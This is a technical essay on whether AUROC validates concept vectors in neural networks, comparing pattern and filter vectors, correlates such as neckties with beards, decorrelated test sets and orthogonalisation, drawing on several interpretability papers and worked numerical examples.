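A network that has learned the timestamp shortcut needs correcting, and a concept vector can tell the training procedure what to unlearn. The method that Pahde and colleagues use trains the network further with an added penalty,

penalty = (∇h(a) · v)²

which is large when the class score h changes along the vector v. If v points the wrong way, the penalty suppresses the wrong thing.

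They then printed a timestamp on every test image. VGG16's accuracy was 0.82 on the clean images and 0.28 on the timestamped ones. Correction with the pattern vector raised accuracy on the timestamped images to 0.69, while correction with the four filter vectors raised it only to between 0.30 and 0.37. They also estimated how much of each decision came from the part of the image under the timestamp, a share they call artefact relevance. This share fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern vector and to between 0.54 and 0.60 with the filter vectors.

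The advantage was much smaller in other networks. The table gives the best of the four filter vectors in each case. The ResNet18 figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Pahde and colleagues. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | Accuracy with timestamps: uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern | Artefact relevance: uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
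| ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| ViT | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The two measures don't always improve together. On ResNet18, the pattern vector raised accuracy by 0.19 but hardly changed the relevance, and accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Filters sometimes work better than the pattern vector. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression brought ResNet18's accuracy to 0.74, while the pattern vector brought it only to 0.67. Pahde and colleagues think this may be due to useful signals that correlate with brightness.

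The details of the correction also seem to matter a lot. In the earlier version, EfficientNet-B0 reached 0.50 on brightened X-rays with the support vector machine's vector and 0.61 with the pattern vector. In the final version, it reached 0.75 with both vectors. A wrong angle can ruin shortcut removal, as it did in VGG16, but the results don't support a general estimate of how much harm it does.

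Pahde and colleagues say that filter vectors may be a better choice than pattern vectors when the task is to detect whether a concept is present.

### Does the reference favour pattern vectors?

An obvious objection to the cosine results is that the reference favors pattern vectors. The reference rᵢ is the difference between a pair's activations with and without the concept, and a pattern vector is the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Averaging rᵢ over all the pairs therefore gives exactly the pattern vector of the paired dataset. The vector with the highest possible alignment score is the average of the rᵢ after scaling each to length 1, which will usually be close to that pattern vector. A filter vector is therefore very unlikely to score higher than the pattern vector.

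The objection is stronger because the experimenters chose which images contained the concept. The difference of means also picks up anything else that distinguishes the two groups of images. The experimenters added timestamps only to melanoma photographs, so comparing these with photographs of all other lesions would mix some "melanoma" into the pattern vector. But within the melanoma class, timestamps weren't correlated with any other feature, whereas neckties are correlated with beards.

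When another feature is correlated with the concept, a filter vector can point more accurately than a pattern vector. Suppose a necktie adds 1 to neuron 1, a beard adds 1 to neuron 2, and there is no noise. Half of the people with neckties have beards, compared with a tenth of the others. The pattern vector for neckties is (1, 0.4), which is 22 degrees from the true direction, (1, 0). A support vector machine finds the true direction because neuron 1 alone separates the classes. Both vectors have an AUROC of 1. An experiment with randomly placed timestamps can't produce this case, so it doesn't show that pattern vectors point more accurately in general.

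The height of the cosine curves is also hard to interpret, because the same timestamp may change the activation differently in each image. If half of the squared length of each rᵢ comes from a change common to all images and the other half from a change specific to that image, even a perfect vector would have an average cosine of about 0.71.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the paired reference. The FunnyBirds test relies on knowing which parts the network must use, and the shortcut tests measure accuracy. Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks for band-aids that were already in the ISIC2019 photographs. In VGG16, the pattern vector reduced artefact relevance from 0.51 to 0.31, while the filters reduced it to between 0.43 and 0.50. Accuracy was barely higher with the pattern vector (0.79) than with the best filters (0.78). For this test they pasted band-aids onto clean images.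 This is itself an edit, so the test rewards a network for ignoring the edit's direction, which seems right for shortcut removal.

The experimental setup therefore partly biases the comparison between recipes, but the evidence against AUROC is mostly sound.

The paired reference represents how adding the concept changes the activation. AUROC ranked the vectors in the wrong order by that standard.

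### One direction to write and another to read

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give every concept two directions and think it is a mistake to look for a single correct one. The encoding direction is the one along which the network writes the concept into an activation, and the decoding direction is the one used to read it back out. These correspond to Haufe and colleagues' pattern and filter. In the simplest version of the model, with one encoding direction s and one distractor direction d, the decoding direction w satisfies w·d = 0 and w·s = 1.

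In the example of the six photographs, the pattern vector is the encoding direction and the classifier's vector is the decoding direction, so both are correct. On this view, Pahde and colleagues measured a low cosine for filter vectors because they compared a decoding direction with an encoding one, not because the vectors were wrong. The mistake is using a filter vector for a task that needs the encoding direction, such as steering or a sensitivity test.

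Doumanoglou and colleagues use the decoding direction to find where in an image a concept appears, and the encoding direction to find how the prediction changes with the amount of the concept. To show how much a concept at one place in the image contributes to a class, they multiply a number obtained from the decoding direction by one obtained from the encoding direction.

They estimate the encoding direction from the decoder's output with the conversion that Haufe and colleagues derived. Correlated concepts cause trouble here too. If neckties and beards have encoding directions s₁ and s₂, even a perfect necktie decoder gives

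estimate = s₁ + b·s₂

where b is the slope of a regression of the amount of beard on the amount of necktie. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn their pairs from unlabelled images and report that the method recovers the known pairs in synthetic data. That is encouraging for cases that satisfy the model, but it can't show whether a real layer does.

### A trained classifier as the reference

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models use concept vectors as detectors. Such a model projects an activation onto one vector for each of many concepts, and a small final classifier predicts the class from the resulting scores alone. Pahde and colleagues say filter vectors should do better in these models, since the final classifier can compensate for a vector's wrong angle.

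It can compensate for more than that. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models with random vectors classified images about as well as models with the same number of real concept vectors. Suppose that the activations vary in only m dimensions, and that the columns of a matrix U span them. If the rows of P are at least m random vectors, the scores are s = Pa, and the final classifier can recover the whole activation:

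a = U(PU)⁺s

⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. The final classifier therefore doesn't need the scores to have their intended meanings. This result is about predicting classes, and it doesn't imply that a random vector can detect stripes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues evaluated the vectors themselves on Elements, a synthetic set of images of simple objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They took the reference direction for each concept from a classifier trained on the full task dataset with true labels. The reference direction is therefore a filter vector, the kind that Pahde and colleagues found to be misaligned.

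Whether AUROC ranks two vectors correctly can depend on the choice of reference. In the Gaussian necktie example, Fisher's vector has a higher AUROC than the pattern vector, and the cosine between the two is 0.78. This ranking is correct if the reference is the best classifier, but wrong if the reference is the edit.

Schmalwasser and colleagues report accuracy at detecting concepts, which unlike AUROC depends on a cut-off. The table shows their averages over all concepts.

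| Images and labels used for training | Cosine to reference | Accuracy on images like those in training | Accuracy on task images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Visually different images | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

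In the second row, the direction is almost perfect but accuracy is poor. A misplaced cut-off would explain this, and is plausible because the training images contain several objects and the task images contain only one. AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, would probably have been high.

The last row is the most striking, because vectors almost perpendicular to the reference detect the concepts with 98% accuracy. The 0.75 in that row is expected, since a quarter of the labels are noisy. The noise may not be the only cause of the low cosine. The vectors in this row come from a different training recipe than those in the other rows, and two more sets from the same recipe, with labels generated by other AI models, had cosines of only 0.05. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't report a run of this recipe with clean labels, which would show whether the recipe also lowers the cosine.

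A near-zero cosine and good detection are compatible in any case. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, the AUROC of a vector w can be written as

AUROC(w) = Φ( ρ · √(dᵀS⁻¹d / 2) )

where ρ is the correlation, within a class, between the scores from w and the scores from Fisher's vector. So AUROC measures how well two sets of scores agree, and two vectors at a large angle can give almost the same scores. Add a third neuron to the necktie example that is unrelated to neckties and hardly varies, with variance 0.0001. The vector (1.25, −1, 20) is 85 degrees from Fisher's vector (1.25, −1, 0), but both have an AUROC of 0.999. The large third weight makes up most of the vector's length and hardly affects its scores. Even when the best classifier is the reference, then, a high AUROC need not mean a small angle.

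The failure of the vectors trained on visually different images is easier to miss, because they detected the concept with 98% accuracy in images like those they were trained on. On the task images, their accuracy was 77% and their cosine to the reference was 0.47. The final classifier still predicted the classes perfectly from their scores, but when Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule that maps true concepts to classes, class accuracy fell to 21%.

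As a warning sign, they suggest training a classifier to distinguish the concept images from the task images, which doesn't require concept labels for the task images. The more easily the classifier distinguishes them, the less one should trust the concept vectors on the task. This measure's correlation with the actual loss of accuracy between the two kinds of images was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on photographs of birds.

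## Tests on changed data: vectors that read a correlate

Suppose that 90% of the people with neckties in some set of photographs have beards, compared with 10% of the people without neckties. Take a vector along which every bearded face scores 1 and every other face scores 0, whether or not there is a necktie. Its AUROC for neckties is

AUROC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The first term is the chance that only the person with the necktie has a beard. The bracket is the chance that the two scores are equal because both people have beards or neither does. A vector that ignores neckties would therefore look like a good necktie detector. On photographs in which half of each group has beards, its AUROC would be 0.50.

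The pattern vector does respond to neckties, but it responds to beards as well. If a necktie changes the activation by c and a beard changes it by b, then

difference of means = c + (0.9 − 0.1)b = c + 0.8b

When c and b are at right angles, this vector is 39 degrees from c if the two are equally long, and 58 degrees from c if b is twice as long as c.

The table shows how three vectors would score on different test photographs if c and b each had length 1 and the noise were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

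| Vector | Beards on 90% of wearers, 10% of others | Beards on half of each group | Beards only on people without neckties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie direction, c | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Pattern vector, c + 0.8b | 0.953 | 0.824 | 0.587 |
| Beard direction, b | 0.837 | 0.500 | 0.079 |

The pattern vector scores higher than the true direction on the original photographs and lower on the balanced ones. Changing the test data reveals the error only because the data are noisy. Without noise, people with neckties would score 1 or 1.8 along the pattern vector and the others would score 0 or 0.8, so its AUROC would be 1 in all three columns. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, makes the same point with a score equal to the concept plus a fraction of the correlate. That score ranks perfectly, even though it changes whenever the correlate does.

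### Vectors trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke looked for this problem in ResNet50, using 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. The images came from Broden, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images that contain it and 50 that don't.

They then trained a second, deliberately wrong vector for each object. For horses, they ran the horse classifier on further images without horses, collected 50 that it mistook for horse images, and trained a new classifier to separate these from ordinary images without horses. The resulting vector, which they call a false-positive vector, was trained without any images of horses.

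On test images with and without the object, the false-positive vectors were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the standard vectors. The mean cosine between the two kinds of vector was 0.62. Sinks and toilets often appear in the same rooms, and their standard vectors had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard vectors' accuracy comes from correlates.

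The false positives for "car" support this reading, since they tend to show roads and buildings. But those for "dog" tend to show other animals, and fur and legs, which cows also have, are features of dogs themselves, not just things that appear with dogs.

The selection procedure also makes the two vectors similar. The false positives are images that score high along the standard vector, so their average activation lies further along it than that of ordinary images. If the noise were equal in every direction, the difference of means from a large number of false positives would be exactly parallel to the standard vector, even if the standard vector pointed exactly along the concept. The experiment shows that a vector can detect horses fairly well without any horses in its training images, but it doesn't show how far the standard vector is from the right direction.

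### Horses on new backgrounds

A more direct test is to change the scene around the object. Horses usually stand in pastures, so a vector that relies on grass should fail when the horse is somewhere else. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of their test images with random images that lacked the object. They also tested vectors trained with object outlines to predict where the object is in the image. The last column of the table is a segmentation score, explained below.

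| Vector | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Segmentation-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Average of classifier and segmentation-trained | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the classifier and pattern vectors hardly detected the objects on new backgrounds. The segmentation-trained vector was the worst on the original images and the best on the swapped ones.

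A layer of ResNet50 keeps a grid of positions, and projecting onto a vector adds up the contributions from all of them. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline. For the classifier vectors it was 0.161, so 84% came from outside. This may be better than it sounds, since an evenly spread map would score only the object's share of the image area. Positions just outside the outline can also respond to the object, because each position in a late layer receives information from a large part of the image.

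The swapped backgrounds also exaggerate the problem somewhat. Some objects cover only about 1% of the image, and a new background adds variation of its own, so even a correct vector would probably lose some accuracy. Vectors trained to locate the object scored only 0.590, which suggests that the test is hard. Still, the classifier vectors lost 28 percentage points and the segmentation-trained vectors only 4, which is hard to explain unless the classifiers relied heavily on backgrounds.

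### From accuracy to AUROC

These results are accuracies, which depend on a cut-off. With equal Gaussian scatter and a cut-off halfway between the class means, accuracy and AUROC are both functions of the distance m between the means, in standard deviations:

accuracy = Φ(m/2)  and  AUROC = Φ(m/√2)

An accuracy of 81% then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89, and 74% to 0.82. These figures are rough because the accuracies are averages over many concepts, but they suggest that false-positive vectors would also have fairly high AUROCs.

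The conversion is less certain for swapped backgrounds, because losing the pasture may lower the scores of all horse images and leave many below the original cut-off. If the classifier vectors still rejected 83% of the images without the object, an overall accuracy of 0.551 would mean that they detected only 27% of the images with it. These two rates give one point on the ROC curve, and the area under a curve through that point could be anything from 0.23 to 0.88. If the scores of both groups were Gaussian with equal variance, the area would be about 0.60, down from about 0.91 on the original images. Most of the drop would therefore probably appear in AUROC too, but confirming this would require recomputing AUROC on the swapped images.

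### Why pattern vectors do badly here

Pattern vectors pointed more accurately than filter vectors in the paired-edit experiments, but they did slightly worse in these tests. They had lower accuracy on swapped backgrounds and a lower segmentation score, and changing the background moved activations further along them.

The two results are compatible. The timestamps in those experiments had no correlate within their class, whereas horses in Broden appear with pastures, and the difference of means includes the full pasture term. Like AUROC, accuracy on swapped backgrounds doesn't measure an angle. So this test shows that pattern vectors depend on backgrounds, but not that they point less accurately than classifier vectors.

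Adding training images kept improving the classifier vectors but not the pattern vectors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain this with a correlate that appears in 99 of 100 images with the concept. The one exception hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to accommodate it.

It is less obvious why the classifier vectors also did so badly. One hypothesis, which these experiments don't test directly, is that the training sets were too small for the number of dimensions. The layer produces about 100,000 numbers for an image of standard size, and each classifier saw 100 images. With so many dimensions, the noise in one image is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other. A hard-margin classifier can then put each image on the correct side by adding a small multiple of that image's own activation to its weights. If these multiples are nearly equal, the weights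 are

w ∝ Σ yᵢaᵢ

where yᵢ is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for those without. With equal numbers of each, this is just the difference of means, including its correlates.

Small samples may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. The classifier and pattern vectors were almost identical with 10 training examples, but they differed noticeably with 50, the number used for the accuracies in the table. Giving every grid position the same weights, which greatly reduces the number of weights to learn, raised the classifier's accuracy on swapped backgrounds only from 0.551 to 0.571.

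*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simulation that having many dimensions can make a classifier rely on a correlate. Each of the 1,000 training examples had one coordinate for the concept, one for the correlate, and many for noise. The correlate's coordinate was five times as large as the concept's and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. With enough noise coordinates, logistic regression classified most examples by the correlate and used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

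Whitening the data first (transforming it so that all directions vary equally and independently) improved accuracy a lot. The classifier then had nearly perfect accuracy on the test data when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples.

In this simulation, the pattern vector is 76 degrees from the concept because the class means differ by 2 in the concept's coordinate and by 8 in the correlate's. By the large-sample formula that Holstege and colleagues derive, a whitened classifier would be about 13 degrees off with twice as many noise coordinates as examples, and nearly all of that error comes from the noise coordinates. Which recipe gives the more accurate direction therefore depends on whether the main problem is noise or a correlate.

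### Equal AUROC, unequal sensitivity

Klein measured AUROC directly for concepts in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The correlate was present in 90% of the training texts with the concept and 10% of those without, the same correlation as in the photographs at the start of this section. For each pair of concept and correlate, Klein computed 70 vectors, using several recipes at seven depths in the model.

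The test changed only the correlate in a text, for example by rewriting what a restaurant review says about the food while leaving the service alone. The sensitivity of a "service" vector to food is the resulting change in score, divided by the gap between the average scores of good-service and bad-service reviews. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the food moves the score as much as changing the service does. In the necktie arithmetic, the pattern vector's sensitivity to beards is 0.8.

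The table gives the range of sensitivities among vectors whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.966 to 0.998.

| Concept | Correlate | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
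| Negative review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

So two surgeon-or-nurse vectors with nearly the same AUROC could differ more than fourfold in their sensitivity to gender. A higher AUROC didn't reliably go with lower sensitivity either. Across the settings, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

Correlations in the training sample matter more than correlations in ordinary text. Negative and positive reviews use the first person about equally often, but vectors became sensitive to first-person use when Klein selected training reviews in which it was correlated with the rating. Training on balanced data removed most of the systematic effect. Projecting out the correlate's direction before training also helped. For gender in Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 without reducing AUROC.

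A vector can have a high sensitivity to a correlate and still point in the right direction. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83. If changes in service and food move the activation equally far, a vector that points exactly along service will have a sensitivity to food of 0.65 to 0.83, because a change in food moves the activation partly along service. A vector with a low sensitivity to food would have to deviate from the service direction. The edits are also imperfect. Two AI judges accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits as having changed the food and nothing else important, and their agreement was poor to moderate.

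### Controls with random labels

Well before these experiments, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether a probe finds grammar in a language model or memorises the task. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

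A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike natural language, partly because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control.

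Random labels reveal memorisation, but they can't show whether a probe relies on a correlate, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to any correlates. If someone shuffled the necktie labels, the AUROC of a probe that detected only beards would fall from 0.90 to about 0.50. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model's answers to medical questions are correct. Their AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled labels. The paper takes this drop to mean that the probes read correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states", but probes that read a correlate of correctness would show the same drop.

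A better control shuffles labels only among examples that have the same value of the correlate. For neckties, this means shuffling separately among people with and without beards. The shuffled labels would still be correlated with beards, so the beard detector would score 0.90 on both the real and shuffled labels, which would show that it doesn't detect neckties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses this kind of control. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run, and earlier states work more often. Shuffling labels among states at the same position preserves this pattern. The real probes still score higher than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

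A probe may use a correlate even when it has no need to. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for hard-margin classifiers on data that the concept's own features separate perfectly. All it takes is a correlate that separates the examples closest to the boundary. Take four examples, with the concept's feature first and the correlate's second:

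- with the concept: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- without the concept: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The first feature is enough to separate the classes, and the second is equally common in both. But the two examples nearest the boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also differ in the second feature. Using both features moves them further from the boundary, so the classifier's vector is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the concept's direction. The difference of means is (4, 0), which points in the concept's direction. Both vectors have an AUROC of 1. A correlate that is equally common in both classes of the training set can therefore still affect the vector.

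Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score to detect a probe's reliance on a correlate. The score compares the probe's accuracy on examples that break the correlation with a clean probe's accuracy on the same examples. They train the clean probe only on examples where the correlate is always present or always absent.

How much a concept vector relies on a correlate seems to depend on how strong the correlation is. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes recovered known concepts consistently when the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data was at most 0.5, and did worse at higher correlations. In the necktie photographs, with equal numbers in each group, the correlation is 0.8.

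### Choosing a layer by its score

Researchers often use the same score to choose which layer to use. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for instance, uses the layer whose probe has the highest average AUROC. This can favour a layer where a correlate is easier to read. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But the difference in accuracy between real and random labels was larger in the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0).

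Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that high-scoring vectors for the same concept can lead to opposite conclusions in different layers. On the Elements images, which they created, their vectors for each shape were over 93% accurate in every layer they used. Yet the TCAV scores of the "cross" vectors indicated a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In ResNet50, vectors for stripes were over 96% accurate in every layer tested, but only those in the penultimate layer indicated that stripes make "tiger" more likely.

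This is partly because a vector in one layer may have no exact counterpart in the next. If a vector adds 2 to a neuron and the network then replaces negative values with zero, the result rises by 2 when the neuron started at 3, but only by 1 when it started at −1. No single vector in the next layer can reproduce both changes.

Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on images in which only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and the TCAV score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", where colour is irrelevant. The network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so the researchers think it probably did not use redness. Location can also be a correlate. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the "stripes" vector had most of its weight on the left side of the image.

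Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in ResNet50 where moving along the "dog" vector did not particularly favour dog breeds. They attribute this to the vector's poor alignment with the concept, since later layers usually separate concepts better. A minimum AUROC is useful for rejecting layers where a vector can't detect the concept at all, but small differences above that minimum are a poor reason to choose one layer over another.

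### Building a decorrelated test set

A good way to find correlates is to look at the highest-scoring images that lack the concept. For "car", some of these false positives show roads. A researcher who suspects that a necktie vector responds to beards can label each photograph for both, and test on equal numbers from the four resulting groups. Klein instead weights the groups differently, so the same examples can be used to score a vector at several levels of correlation.

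Two further scores are useful. One is the AUROC on people who have a necktie or a beard but not both, the third test set in the table of beards above. When Klein used this score to choose among vectors for restaurant service in Qwen, the average sensitivity to food fell from 0.69 to 0.54, while the ordinary AUROC fell by only 0.012. The other is the AUROC for beards, computed separately for people with and without neckties. It should be 0.5 if the vector doesn't respond to beards. For the pattern vector in that table it is 0.81. Without noise it would be 1, so this check reveals the error even when the necktie AUROC is perfect. As with sensitivity, a correct vector can fail this check if the necktie and beard directions aren't at right angles.

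The rarest group limits how precise the test can be. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.023 with 100 examples in each class and 0.051 with 20.

A decorrelated set tests only for the correlates that someone thought of. Balancing beards does not remove the correlation between neckties and jackets or offices. Shirt collars are harder to balance, because hardly anyone wears a necktie without one. Edited images can supply the missing combinations, but editing may leave artifacts that affect the network's activations. Hard negatives, which lack the concept but share its usual cues, also test only for the cues that someone chose.

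A stable score can also be uninformative. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes an attempt to use Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water. The three image models did not seem to pick up this correlation, so the balanced test set gave only a noisy measurement.

Finally, balancing beards has no effect on distractors unrelated to neckties. If Fisher's vector in the lighting example doesn't respond to beards, it will keep its high AUROC on the balanced photographs and still be 39 degrees off.

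## Monitoring AUROC while concept vectors are made orthogonal

In the earlier photographs, 90% of people with neckties and 10% of the others have beards. If half of the people wear neckties, the pattern vectors for necktie and beard are c + 0.8b and b + 0.8c. When c and b are equally long and orthogonal (at right angles), the cosine between the pattern vectors is 0.98, so steering along either one adds both a necktie and a beard. Erogullari and colleagues found similar overlap among the pattern vectors for CelebA's 40 attributes. For example, the vectors for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth are very similar. Their method turns the pattern vectors until they are orthogonal, and the researchers use AUROC to check that the vectors stay correct during this process.

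### The penalty and the stopping rule

The method minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = (pattern loss) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept vector, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the vectors have length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are their cosines, and the second term is the sum of the squared cosines between different vectors. This term is zero only when all the vectors are orthogonal. The weight α sets how much orthogonality counts.

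The pattern loss is the squared error from predicting activations from labels. Expanding the square shows that each concept contributes

k·s²·‖v − p‖² + constant

where k is the number of images, s² the variance of the labels, v the current vector and p the concept's pattern vector. So the first term holds each vector close to its pattern vector, and the second pushes the vectors apart. With labels of +1 and −1, s² is 1 for a concept in half of the images and 0.19 for one in 5% of them, which means that the penalty can turn a rare concept's vector more easily. Neither term contains AUROC, and neither contains any information about what an edit to the image would do.

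A variant multiplies the cosines of chosen pairs by a factor β before squaring them, which multiplies the penalty on those pairs by β². Choosing pairs with a high cosine focuses the penalty on the largest overlaps.

Erogullari and colleagues measure a concept's orthogonality as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its vector and the others. In a layer with 512 neurons, two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so a set of random vectors would score about 0.965, close to the perfect score of 1. The orthogonality score therefore needs a second measure, which is AUROC averaged over the concepts. Erogullari and colleagues suggest stopping the optimisation when the average AUROC falls below a threshold, or when the average drop or the largest drop for any concept becomes too big. The choice of stopping rule matters with 40 concepts, because one vector's AUROC could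 fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and lower the average by only 0.01.

### What happened to the scores

Erogullari and colleagues experimented with VGG16 and ResNet18, using activations from the last convolutional layer. Their datasets were CelebA and a version of FunnyBirds that they generated with 50 classes and a built-in correlation between beaks and tails. Each type of beak came with one particular type of tail 70% of the time and with each of the other two 15%. They started from the pattern vectors and trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data), with α at 0.1 for VGG16 on FunnyBirds and 0.01 otherwise.

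The vectors became almost or completely orthogonal in every case. In most runs the average AUROC rose at first, then gradually declined and settled slightly lower. Erogullari and colleagues conclude that the method achieves disentanglement "without compromising directional correctness".

The change in AUROC varied between concepts, which the averages don't show. In VGG16 on CelebA, "Pale Skin" gained the most AUROC, "Young" lost the most, and "Black Hair" changed the least, although all 40 vectors became more orthogonal. AUROC rose for some attributes and fell for others, both among those associated with women and among those associated with men. Erogullari and colleagues describe some concepts as gaining "improved directional correctness", but the improvement they measured was in AUROC.

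The drop in AUROC for "Young" may mean that the vector now represents the concept less well. CelebA also has labels for grey hair, baldness, receding hairlines and bags under the eyes, which are partly what makes a face look old. A "Young" vector that is orthogonal to the vectors for all of these has therefore lost part of what it should represent. Erogullari and colleagues don't investigate the cause of the drop.

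They also trained vectors from random starting points with values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became fully orthogonal and their average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At much larger values, the penalty outweighed the pattern loss, leaving orthogonal vectors with little connection to their concepts. The orthogonality score was still perfect for these vectors, but AUROC fell sharply, so it was useful for detecting that they were meaningless.

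### Why AUROC might rise at first

Erogullari and colleagues think the early rise probably comes from optimising the vectors jointly, which "encourages a better use of latent space", and they treat the rise as an improvement in direction. Another explanation, which they did not test, follows from the theory of AUROC. A pattern vector generally doesn't have the highest possible AUROC, so turning it can raise the score even if the new direction is no more accurate.

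The beard example shows that AUROC can rise and then fall while the direction steadily improves. The orthogonal pair closest to c + 0.8b and b + 0.8c is c and b. As the penalty turns the necktie vector from the pattern vector to c, its AUROC changes as follows (with the same noise as before, a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction).

| Angle from the necktie direction c | AUROC, original photographs | AUROC, beards on half of each group |
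|---|---|---|
| 39° (pattern vector) | 0.953 | 0.824 |
| 28° | 0.956 | 0.870 |
| 19° | 0.953 | 0.898 |
| 10° | 0.943 | 0.915 |
| 0° | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Stopping at the highest AUROC would leave the vector 28 degrees from the correct direction, and stopping when AUROC fell below its starting value would leave it 19 degrees away. The correct direction has the lowest score in the middle column. On photographs in which beards are balanced, AUROC rises throughout, so a decorrelated set would make a better monitor here.

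In the lighting example, making the concept vectors orthogonal raises AUROC but makes their directions worse. A necktie adds 3 to neuron 1, and lighting raises both neurons equally. Suppose "brightly lit" is also a labelled concept, unrelated to neckties. The pattern vectors, (1, 0) for neckties and (1, 1) for lighting, are then both correct but only 45 degrees apart. Making them orthogonal turns each by 22.5 degrees in opposite directions. The necktie vector becomes (1, −0.41), and its AUROC rises from 0.971 to 0.996 because it picks up less of the lighting. The lighting vector's AUROC also rises because it picks up less of the neckties. A researcher monitoring the average AUROC would see a clear improvement even though both vectors are now 22.5 degrees off, and balanced photographs wouldn't reveal the error.

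So AUROC ends lower in the example where orthogonalisation corrects the vectors and higher in the one where it makes them worse. Real layers probably contain both effects, and we can't separate them using the AUROC curves from CelebA and FunnyBirds.

### Neckties with mustaches, and a timestamp shortcut

Steering gives better evidence that the orthogonal vectors are an improvement. Erogullari and colleagues computed necktie vectors in a diffusion autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a list of numbers and can generate a new image from an altered list. Adding the original pattern vector to a face's encoding produced a necktie, but also mustaches and eyeglasses. The orthogonalised vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. The evidence is a set of example images, without a count of how often each vector added something unwanted.

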